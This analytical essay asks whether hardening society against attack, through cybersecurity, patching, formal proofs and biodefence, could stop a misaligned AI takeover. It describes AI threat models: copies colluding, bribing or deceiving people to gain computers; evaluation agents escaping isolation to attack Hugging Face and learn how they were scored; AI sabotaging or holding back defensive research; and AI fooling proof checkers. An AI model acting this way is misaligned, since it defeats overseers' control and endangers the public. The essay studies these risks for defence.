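Byrnes does not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve the problem. He sees only drastic remedies. Someone could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. People could hand the defence to friendly but non-corrigible AGIs, which would not let people correct them or shut them down and so would not have to wait for permission. Or the world could build a massive defence after AGI causes a first catastrophe. Some of these remedies may be technically possible, but Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to carry them out, because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use AGIs aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could be disastrous.

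*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* makes the related argument that once many people have AGIs, whoever attacks first will probably win, even if every AGI faithfully obeys its owner. The author hopes that the first governments to have AGI will declare a global moratorium on further development, share the benefits widely to win other countries over, and use their own AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible.

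Byrnes's pessimism is most convincing about attacks that nobody could reverse. Optimists can point out that law-abiding people have kept criminals more or less under control for thousands of years, although criminals ignore the rules. Well-behaved AIs may likewise outnumber rogue ones and have better equipment. But a society that can survive many successful crimes might not survive one successful attack by an AGI. If a society can survive the first attack, its defenders have time to catch up, even though lawyers and committees slow them down.

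He also wrote before AI made software proofs easy to produce. That progress could close many digital routes, so he now looks too pessimistic about cybersecurity. But it does not give a defensive AI more legal authority or make its owners more willing to trust it.

### Defeat by numbers

Demski's objection depends on an attacker much cleverer than its opponents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who writes about AI risk, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces,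 including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

To take round numbers, if training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and each copy uses 10<sup>14</sup> per second, a copy needs about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a year, so the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. The result depends heavily on how much computation training takes. A system trained with only 10<sup>26</sup> operations would give about 30,000 copies, although its owners could buy more computers and run many more.

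The copies could earn money, rent further computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves. Karnofsky expects people to do most of this for them, because additional copies would be profitable. The AIs would mostly behave well until they could act together, much as revolutionaries avoid isolated uprisings that are sure to fail. They would also need somewhere to run without the risk of being shut down, so they might bribe, deceive or threaten people into buying property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that people in civil wars can start fighting very quickly.

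Large numbers help an attacker find an open route, since 300 million AI copies can search many systems for flaws at once. They also make a conspiracy harder to hide. If each copy had a one in a million chance of giving the plan away, 300 million copies would give it away about 300 times. Those leaks might stop the plan, but only if someone noticed one and others believed the warning.

Hardening should work better against AIs of human ability than against superintelligence, because human experts can anticipate much of what human-level AIs would try. Defenders could also run millions of copies to search for the flaws that attackers would exploit, but only if those copies were not conspiring with the attackers, and Karnofsky's scenario assumes that they would be.

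### Whether a strong domain can offset a weak one

The argument about routes also applies to whole fields of technology. The computer scientist Wei Dai has argued that AI will speed up research in every direction, and that if even one line of research favours attackers, that may be enough to cause human extinction or destabilise the world. When Wiblin raised this argument with Buterin in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Buterin replied that domains that favour defence can compensate for those that favour attack. He said that cannons made castles useless, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago.

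One reader published an objection that strong defence against hacking does not seem to make up for weak defence against biological weapons, or the reverse. The reader also thought that nuclear weapons obviously make modern warfare favour attackers. Otto and SammyDMartin generalise the objection into a "single domain theorem": if attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails. This is true almost by definition, so the open question is whether winning in any one domain is enough.

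Buterin and his critic are each right about some attacks. Cyber defence helps prevent a pandemic if the attacker has to hack a laboratory to start one. It does not help against an attacker that has its own laboratory, and it cannot treat a disease that is already spreading. Strong defences in one domain therefore make up for weak defences in another only when the attacker has to get through both.

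In the same interview Buterin said that fixing cybersecurity would "kneecap" every scenario in which a superintelligence hacks things. In the earlier example, if 12 of the 20 routes depend on hacking and perfect cybersecurity closes all 12, the chance of closing every route rises from 36 to 66 per cent. There is still about a one in three chance that at least one of the other eight stays open.

A better defence in one place can encourage an attack in another. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a 2026 essay, describes an imaginary country that builds impenetrable walls along its borders. A neighbour has secretly stockpiled contagious biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The neighbour loses that fear once the walls can contain the disease. A misaligned AI cannot catch a disease, so it would have a reason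 to avoid a pandemic only while it needed people to run its power stations and repair its computers.

### How much the attacker has to win

The same essay defines the offence–defence balance as the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's, and shows that the ratio depends on what the attacker wants. In its example, seizing half of a mountainous country costs three times as much as preventing the seizure. Seizing the whole country might cost only as much as preventing it, because a small population would have to spread its defences too thinly. So although an attacker needs more resources for a complete victory, the cost of preventing one may rise even faster.

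In other cases, the defenders benefit because the AI needs a complete victory. Suppose it has to overcome ten independent security zones of the kind Buterin wants, and has a 90 per cent chance against each. Its chance of overcoming all ten is only 35 per cent, because a single failure is enough to stop it. But if its chance against each zone is 99 per cent, it overcomes all ten 90 per cent of the time. Similarly, if a route has five steps, raising the chance of success at each from 80 to 99 per cent raises the chance of completing them all from 33 to 95 per cent.

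Nobody knows how far ahead an AI would have to be to reach such figures. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too much for the defenders, because the stronger AI might find a strategy they had missed or a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine, because a takeover and the spread of new physical infrastructure would both take years. A six-month lead might hardly matter if progress is slow, but it might be decisive in the middle of a fast takeoff.

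The critics' argument is strongest when the AI has a large lead and can settle for a partial victory, and much weaker when it is only slightly better than its opponents and has to win everywhere at the first attempt. But preventing a complete victory would not necessarily save the defenders. Another participant in the discussion of *AI 2027* pointed out that France could have a power grid that no superintelligence can hack and still lose to the robot army that the AI had built in America and China. A well-protected France might deter an AI that needed total control immediately, but one that was content with most of the world's industry could leave France alone until it had a larger army.

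## Whether defences can be installed before they are needed

An AI would need time to build a robot army, but defenders would also need time to secure a power grid. Much of the optimism about hardening concerns an end state in which developers have proved every important program secure and every building has clean air. A critic can agree that this world would be fairly safe and still expect a catastrophe before it is reached. The danger during the transition depends on the exposure window, the time between an attacker becoming able to exploit a weakness and the defence being in place. If an AI can break into a grid's controllers from March and the operator finishes replacing them in September, the AI has six months to attack, however good the new controllers are.

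### Why more effort may help attackers first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides invest more. Some writers on war treat it as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, $6 million will just beat $2 million. In some conflicts, however, greater investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

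Their software example is a program with N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw that the attacker has found and the defender has not is called a zero-day. On average, the attacker ends up with this many:

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws to find, and the attacker and defender put equal effort into finding them. If each finds 100, the defender will have found only about ten of the attacker's 100, leaving the attacker with about 90 zero-days. If better tools let each side find 500, the attacker has about 250. If each finds 900, the attacker has about 90 again, and if each finds all 1,000, the attacker has none. The attacker does well early on because there are so many flaws that the two sides seldom find the same ones.

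Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. A wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because the invader can go round it, as Germany went round France's Maginot Line in 1940. But they do not expect every conflict to turn in the defender's favour. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. On average, two missiles get through if the attacker fires 10, and 200 if it fires 1,000. The attacker therefore gains whenever both sides spend more, unless the ship can fill the air so densely with interceptors that no missile can pass, which they doubt. They think defensive drones might be able to block a swarm of attacking drones in this way, but they are far from certain.

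The software result rests on strong simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort until none remain. Relaxing the first assumption helps the defender, because two sides with similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws. New flaws help the attacker, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders gain a decisive advantage only if they find most flaws faster than programmers add them.

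In the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, which is a more serious problem for hardening. Defenders must also repair the flaws they find. In the version of the argument in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, defenders eventually discover every flaw, but this leaves the attacker nothing to exploit only if every flaw is also repaired. If defenders repair in time a fraction f of the flaws they find, the attacker is left with A × (1 − f × D/N) usable flaws. The next table applies this formula to the same program.

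| Flaws each side finds, out of 1,000 | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 60% | If they fix 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 94 | 98 |
| 500 | 250 | 350 | 450 |
| 900 | 90 | 414 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 800 |

If defenders repair 60 per cent of the bugs they find, the advantage shifts to them late and only slightly. If they repair half or less, it never shifts to them, and every improvement in the shared tools helps the attacker. A forecast that AI will make software secure therefore has to cover repairs as well as finding bugs.

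### The time before a capability spreads

Defenders are better off if they get the new tools first. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the most advanced models first showing a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. During this period, people know what criminals will soon be able to do. Toner thinks that trying to keep an ability out of circulation for good would be both futile and oppressive, because the cost of reproducing it falls so quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today often runs on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

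Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the spread of an ability, for example by keeping a new model private for some months. Researchers can also forecast the ability earlier, as AI companies do when they test how much their models help novices make biological weapons. The extra time helps only if people use it to prepare defences, for example by teaching infrastructure companies about coming attacks, building the best models into security software and stockpiling protective equipment.

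Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies and forecasts risks, chooses responses, carries them out, and measures whether they work, then uses the results in its next forecasts. They define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. For example, a grid operator might learn from test results that a model can defeat a certain kind of login, decide to issue physical keys, and then hire people to try to break in. Each round takes time, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can respond. Even a temporary lag could be disastrous if the harm is irreversible. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, even though it was a much slower problem with a simpler cause.

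Toner says that her argument does not cover AI takeover, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there. Timing is part of the reason. Terrorists have to wait until an ability becomes cheap or is leaked, but a misaligned system at a leading company has its abilities from the first day, before anyone outside has begun to prepare. The only buffer is the warning people had from forecasts and earlier models. Toner's idea applies better to a misaligned system from a company that is a year behind, since defenders could use the leader's models during that year.

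In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which showed how little warning a target may get. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. The agents were far from superintelligent and were not trying to take over anything. The attack came from the developer's own test, so Hugging Face could not count on having months to prepare while the ability spread from the developer to criminals.

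### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

How long a buffer defenders need depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws they know about. If a system has 12,000 flaws, and its defenders find 1,000 a month and fix 600, the backlog of known but unfixed flaws grows by 400 a month until the defenders fix flaws faster or have found them all.

| Month | Found so far | Fixed so far | Backlog | Flaws an attacker could still use |
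|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 3,600 | 2,400 | 8,400 |
| 12 | 12,000 | 7,200 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |

The backlog grows for a year, but the system gets safer throughout, because the flaws were there before anyone found them. A long backlog is therefore not in itself a sign of failure. The danger is that attackers get an equally good tool before the repairs are finished in month 20. If they get it at month 12, there are 4,800 flaws left for them to find, and at month 6 there are 8,400. Finding flaws faster would not help, because the finish date depends on how quickly they are repaired. If programmers also added 200 new flaws a month, the work would take 30 months instead of 20.

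Project Glasswing is a real attempt to use such a buffer. It began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so that they could repair important software before other developers had a similar model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's account of the first weeks, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Anthropic model two versions before. Anthropic concluded that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and patch flaws, and no longer on how fast they could find them.

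The queue is clearest for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, because Anthropic publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | about +650 |
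| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | about +100 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | about +550 |

The maintainers patched roughly one flaw for every six or seven new reports. At 100 patches a month, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reported flaws that were open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. There are also delays before flaws are reported and after they are patched. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws that Anthropic's models had produced. Once a patch is released, users still have to install it before it protects them.

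These totals probably exaggerate the danger. Some reports were only weeks old, and a maintainer may fix a flaw without announcing it. Others were less serious than they looked. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws both had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, adds that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. VulnCheck also traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two. That is reassuring about the first seven months, though most attackers presumably did not have a model like Mythos then.

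VulnCheck counts 217 repairs, far fewer than Anthropic, because it uses the entries marked as fixed in a separate public ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that part of it holds and part rests on a misreading. He adds that neither count includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products. Nobody outside these companies can therefore tell how well the whole project is going. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained about this lack of detail and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding Mythos gave defenders much less time than Anthropic supposed, because attackers could already use the other models.

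Repairs seem to be slow more because of how people organise the work than because of any technical limit. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports down because they could not keep up. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security patching for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. His team, which handles security reports for many JavaScript projects, stopped work from 17 September to 6 October to rest. No emergency came up, and September was still the team's busiest month so far for publishing flaws. By contrast, Anthropic reports that companies using a public model to repair their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies could change the code themselves without waiting for a volunteer to read a report.

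Open-source maintainers also seem to be patching faster. They patched about 90 flaws a month over the summer and about 115 a month in the autumn, based on Anthropic's totals and Garrity's figure of 421 patches for early September. Even if the rate kept rising by a quarter every few months, they would take years to catch up with the reports. AI that writes and tests the patches could speed this up much more, as it did for proofs.

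### Hurried patches and quick rewrites

Defenders can move much faster when they are frightened. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. Security researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the patches, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

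The attackers were quick as well, because news of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the security firm's decoy servers received what looked like a first attempt about 16 hours before the patch came out. The decoys could not be broken into, so this shows only that someone was trying. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* states the outcome in its title. Irei asks whether the emergency was real or the industry overreacted. The absence of mass attacks fits either answer, since the quick patching may have prevented them.

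*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) found that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem since 2024, long before the days of frantic work. A month after the patch, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same attack route.

AI also shortens the time defenders have to install a patch after it is announced. Developers traditionally keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready, then give users some weeks to install it before publishing the details. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's warning that AI agents can turn small public clues into a working attack, so this secrecy protects users less than it did. For an operator who installs patches once a quarter, the most dangerous period may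 now begin when a patch is published.

Rushing to install patches can itself cause outages. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

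This trade-off is severe for a grid operator, because a bad patch can cause the very blackout it was meant to prevent. If each patch has a 0.2 per cent chance of disabling an important controller, an operator who installs 12 patches a year has about a 2 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and one who installs 600 has about a 70 per cent chance. Testing each patch on a spare controller lowers the risk but leaves the system unpatched for longer. Physical login keys, a disconnected cable between two networks, or crews who can work the breakers by hand will protect a substation whether or not the latest patch is installed. Anthropic gives similar advice about basic precautions.

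Another option is to replace the software altogether. Well over half of the catalogued flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, like the overflowing buffer in the substation. The programming language Rust is designed to prevent most such errors, so moving a program to Rust can remove thousands of flaws that nobody has found yet. In the backlog example, this would be like reducing the 12,000 flaws to a few thousand at once. Until recently, rewriting a large program was too expensive to consider. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun to Rust in 11 days. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript and had about 535,000 lines of code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months,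 with an AI bill that the lead engineer put at $120,000.

These rewrites make Buterin's expectations about cybersecurity look more realistic than they did in 2025. But they are favourable cases, because each company owned its program, could test it thoroughly and could send out the new version over the internet. A rewrite can also introduce new bugs, and Rust does not protect against stolen passwords. Substation equipment often stays in service for decades, and some of it has to be updated by an engineer on site. With AI, writing the replacement now takes days or months, but installing it across a national grid could still take years.

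### A six-month lead

The pace of AI progress determines how much of this work can be finished in time. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. If other developers speed up as much, an ability that used to take a year to spread will take six months. In the earlier example, attackers would then have 8,400 usable flaws when they got the tool, instead of 4,800.

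*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortens the group's earlier forecasts. Every forecast in it now has AI that can replace the best human AI researchers arriving in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. The forecasts put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. The main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is a narrow basis for so large a claim. Even so, if there is a one in three chance that such a system will exist within 13 months, a four-year hardening programme is a poor thing to rely on.

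Kokotajlo accepts that longer timelines would allow more time to develop and deploy defences. He and Tom Davidson still disagree about whether defenders could survive being six months behind. Davidson thinks they could, because a takeover also needs years of construction.

The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast each side's resources grow. Suppose both sides build robots that help build more robots, and the attacker starts six months earlier. If the number of robots doubles every year, the attacker always has about 1.4 times as many, an advantage that a well-positioned defender might withstand. If it doubles every three months, the attacker has four times as many, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. Davidson's answer is convincing for growth like that of present-day industry, but much less convincing for the later years of *AI 2027*, in which AI-run factories spread faster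 than any human industry ever has.

Davidson's argument also holds only if the attacker depends on slow construction as much as the defender does. This is true of an attacker building a robot army, but one making a virus in a laboratory does not have to build anything on the scale the defence requires. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If 10,000 crews each fitted one building with filters and lamps every working day, they would need more than two years to reach them all, not counting homes. Software attacks are faster still, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not depend on factories. A six-month lead in finding flaws would have covered the period from the start of Glasswing to early October, and by then maintainers had patched only a small part of what Anthropic had reported.

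The same lead in time also means a larger gap in ability than it used to. If models improve at twice the 2025 rate, a company six months behind is as far behind in ability as a company a year behind was in 2025. Davidson could correctly reply that the defenders' AI is improving just as quickly, so it will still reach the attacker's present level in six months. That helps defenders if the attacker's present level is enough to build the defence and the attacker has not yet acted, but not if the attacker can finish within the six months. The years an AI needs to build its own power supply protect people only if the AI cannot do without one or intends to wait until it has one.

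Which of them is right therefore depends on the route. Where an attacker must build a lot in the open, Davidson is probably right that defenders can start late and still catch up. Kokotajlo's worry is better founded for infectious diseases and hacking, where the useful defences are mostly those installed before the attacker can act.

### Whether people prepare in advance

Yudkowsky doubts that people will install defences before they are needed. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, he addressed those who hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI as long as progress is gradual. He complained about the missing remedy for delusions as one example of the failure to prepare. He added that even the Covid pandemic had not led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in fast defences against the next pandemic. Covid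 killed millions of people, which might have been expected to prompt more preparation whether or not such research had anything to do with it.

The PHP emergency supports him. The maintainers had known about the problem for two years and the software ran on most of the web, but mass patching began only after details leaked. The attack on Hugging Face also supports him, since OpenAI's isolation, though built in advance, failed against a risk that people had discussed for decades.

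Glasswing is a partial exception. Anthropic held a model back and let defenders use it first, which is the kind of preparation that Yudkowsky says seldom happens. But the defenders started only when the dangerous model already existed, and seven months later most of the reported open-source flaws were not known to have been fixed. Bernardi and colleagues mention a better example of foresight, a competition for AI that finds and repairs flaws in critical software. DARPA and its counterpart for health research, ARPA-H, funded it because they expected attackers to get similar tools. The competition began in 2023, well before Mythos, and produced useful programs, but it did not eliminate the many flaws that Claude later found.

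The strongest evidence against Yudkowsky is the effort to fix the Year 2000 bug, which predates all of these cases. In the 1990s, many computers stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and replacing software, and the new year began with only minor faults. Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, which is hard to rule out after any successful defence. Either way, owners of critical systems all over the world did extensive, tedious repair work before anything had gone wrong.

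They had several advantages that defenders against AI lack. Everyone knew what the flaw was, nobody was trying to exploit it, and each company could see that its own payroll or billing system would fail. Above all, they knew the date. Someone who wants a utility to replace its controllers before a misaligned system attacks can offer only a forecast like the AI Futures Project's, which gives a wide range of probabilities and no date. The utility's managers may reasonably suspect that the forecast is wrong, and replacing the controllers will cost the same either way.

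## What hardening needs from alignment

If AI can replace the best human researchers within a year or two, AI systems will design and build most of the defences installed after that. They already do some of this work. Claude found many of the flaws that Project Glasswing uncovered, wrote the proofs for the open-source libraries and moved Bun to Rust. A misaligned system in that position could avoid having to defeat a defence by building it badly or failing to invent it.

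Kokotajlo and Abram Demski both raised this objection to Buterin's reply. Viliam, another participant, suggested that a misaligned AI might invent a deadly virus slightly different from all others, then manufacture air filters that stop every virus except that one. Anyone who tested the filters on known viruses would find that they worked.

The damage might be done years before an attack. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, a 2024 post, argues that even if a superintelligence eventually takes over, things will probably have gone wrong earlier, around the time alignment research passes from people to AIs. That transfer has begun, with Anthropic using Claude models to write research code, monitor AI agents and assess the alignment of newer models.

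### Whether people would notice

Tom Davidson doubts that an AI could hold back defensive inventions without being caught. People might notice that it missed an insight it should have had, and they could then train it to stop holding back, which might also remove the misalignment. He proposes a test for OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*. Its employees ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts think of a great idea that the AI missed, the employees have some evidence that the AI is holding back.

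Kokotajlo answers by comparing Consensus-1 to OpenAI. Many people want to prevent a few executives and politicians from gaining unaccountable power through AI. He thinks that if outside experts listed the ten best ways for OpenAI to help, the company might well be doing none of them. Yet few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no consensus that OpenAI obviously ought to be doing those things. Consensus-1 could likewise fund an impressive range of defensive projects but leave out the few that would stop it. Some employees would conclude that it was evil, but too few to get it shut down.

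The problem shows up even in a simple version of Davidson's test. Suppose an honest AI and the experts each listed 50 projects and agreed on 30. The experts' list would contain 20 projects that the AI had left out for innocent reasons. If a dishonest AI deliberately left out one more, the total would be 21, and nobody would find that suspicious. The test works only if the experts can see that one of the 21 is far better than the rest. The company could fund all 21 without identifying the deliberate omission, but it would still need someone other than the suspect AI to do the work.

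Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison with OpenAI was too pessimistic. He expected OpenAI to change course if the American government and most of civil society pressed it to, and he thought OpenBrain's employees would have similar power over their AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and worried about competitors and terrorists, with only a few suspicious people at lower levels. Davidson doubted that a company would put so much effort into the test. So the two of them disagree more about whether the people in charge would be looking for an omission than about whether people could detect one.

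An AI can also propose the right project and then do the research badly. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors were not significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, while the best AI models probably did better. Anthropic reports a more encouraging result. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three overtly sabotaging models and did not wrongly accuse two harmless ones. But five models are a small sample, and the AI that worries Kokotajlo would try to hide its sabotage. Relying on AI auditors also brings back the original problem of knowing whether an AI is honest.

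Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* suggests doing as much of the work as possible during a "sweet spot", when AIs are capable enough to radically improve defences but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity. An AI at that stage could not exploit a hidden weakness on its own, but it might leave one for a more capable successor. Carlsmith is unsure whether people can benefit from such a period, especially for long. One of his main worries is "differential sabotage", in which AIs deliberately do worse on safety work than on other work.

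### An untrusted prover and a trusted checker

Formal methods partly avoid this problem. If a small trusted checker can test a proof, nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Ammann wants to extend this approach to machines controlled by neural networks, for which an ordinary proof may be infeasible. The AI would search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check.

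The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to show that a system settles down. Let x be the distance of a power grid's frequency from its target, and y the gap between the power that the generators supply and the power that customers use, both in convenient units. Suppose the controller changes them every second as follows:

new x = 0.5x + y

new y = 0.5y

The operator wants to know that x will stay below 3 after a disturbance that leaves x at 0 and y at 1. Watching x for a few seconds doesn't settle the matter, because x at first rises from 0 to 1. The AI proposes keeping track of a different quantity, V = x² + 8y². One second later, this becomes

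new V = (0.5x + y)² + 8(0.5y)² = 0.25x² + xy + 3y².

Subtracting this from half of the old V leaves 0.25x² − xy + y², which equals (0.5x − y)². A square is never negative, so V falls by at least half every second, whatever x and y are. V starts at 8 and x² never exceeds V, so x stays below 2.83.

Finding the number 8 takes some searching, but anyone who knows school algebra can check that it works. A hostile AI could not pass off a false certificate. If it proposed x² + y², the checker would reject it because this quantity rises from 1 to 1.25 in the first second. For a real grid, the certificate might be a neural network, and checking it would take a computer, but the AI's motives would be just as irrelevant to the check.

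People would still have to trust several things that the checker does not examine or that it takes for granted.

- **The specification.** The certificate is about the two equations and the limit of 3. If the real generators respond more slowly, or if equipment starts to fail at 2, the algebra is still correct but the grid is not safe.
- **The checker.** A mistake in it could let a false proof through.
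- **The choice of what to defend.** No checker can show that the AI pointed people to the most dangerous weakness, or that an AI which reports finding no proof really looked for one.
- **Work in fields where nothing can be proved.** Nobody can write a proof that a new vaccine has no delayed side effects, or that a personal AI gives its owner honest political advice.

The AI also has some freedom within the specification, because many designs may satisfy it. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, David Dalrymple proposes removing that freedom. People who wanted a protective mask would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape and the most even curvature, until only one design could be the best. The AI would have to prove that its answer was that design. Its only choice would be whether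 to answer, so it could not hide a message or a weakness in the details. But if nobody thought to include unfamiliar viruses in the specification, the best mask might still let one through.

Dalrymple estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. Such tasks are a small part of what companies want from AI, but they are more useful for hardening because he thinks many of them are in critical infrastructure, such as controlling power grids. For biology, he would verify that an automated factory makes only masks and never drones, because this requires a model of the factory, whereas proving that a genetic sequence is harmless would require a model of the human body.

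### Flaws in checkers and in human understanding

Thane Ruthenis thinks a superintelligence would get past these defenses. He was responding to the suggestion that people could make a deal with a misaligned AI and ask it for tools to verify that it was keeping its word. Even if the tools came with mathematical proofs, he expects the AI would design the tools to exploit bugs in the proof-checkers, or "bugs in human minds" that would make people misunderstand what the tools do.

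Events in 2026 support his point about checkers. In one week of July, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in its kernel, the small core that decides whether a proof is valid. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but it did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The second bug, fixed on 28 July, affected Comparator too. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this second bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the second bug, showed that one proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

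In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, only a few lines long, in the proof assistant Lean. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the proof exploited a mismatch in how Lean extracted part of a text. When the starting point was far beyond the end of the text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Together these results imply that an empty text equals one with words in it, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on the compiler, which anyone could see by asking Lean to list the proof's assumptions. The developers merged a fix for the most serious part about three hours after receiving the bug report, and fixing the rest took five days.

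The method can still work despite these bugs, because developers can rerun old proofs whenever they fix a checker. Lean also lists at least four kernels in three programming languages, and anyone may submit another. A false proof would have to pass every kernel the defenders use, including any they write later, though Kumar's demonstration shows that this could happen.

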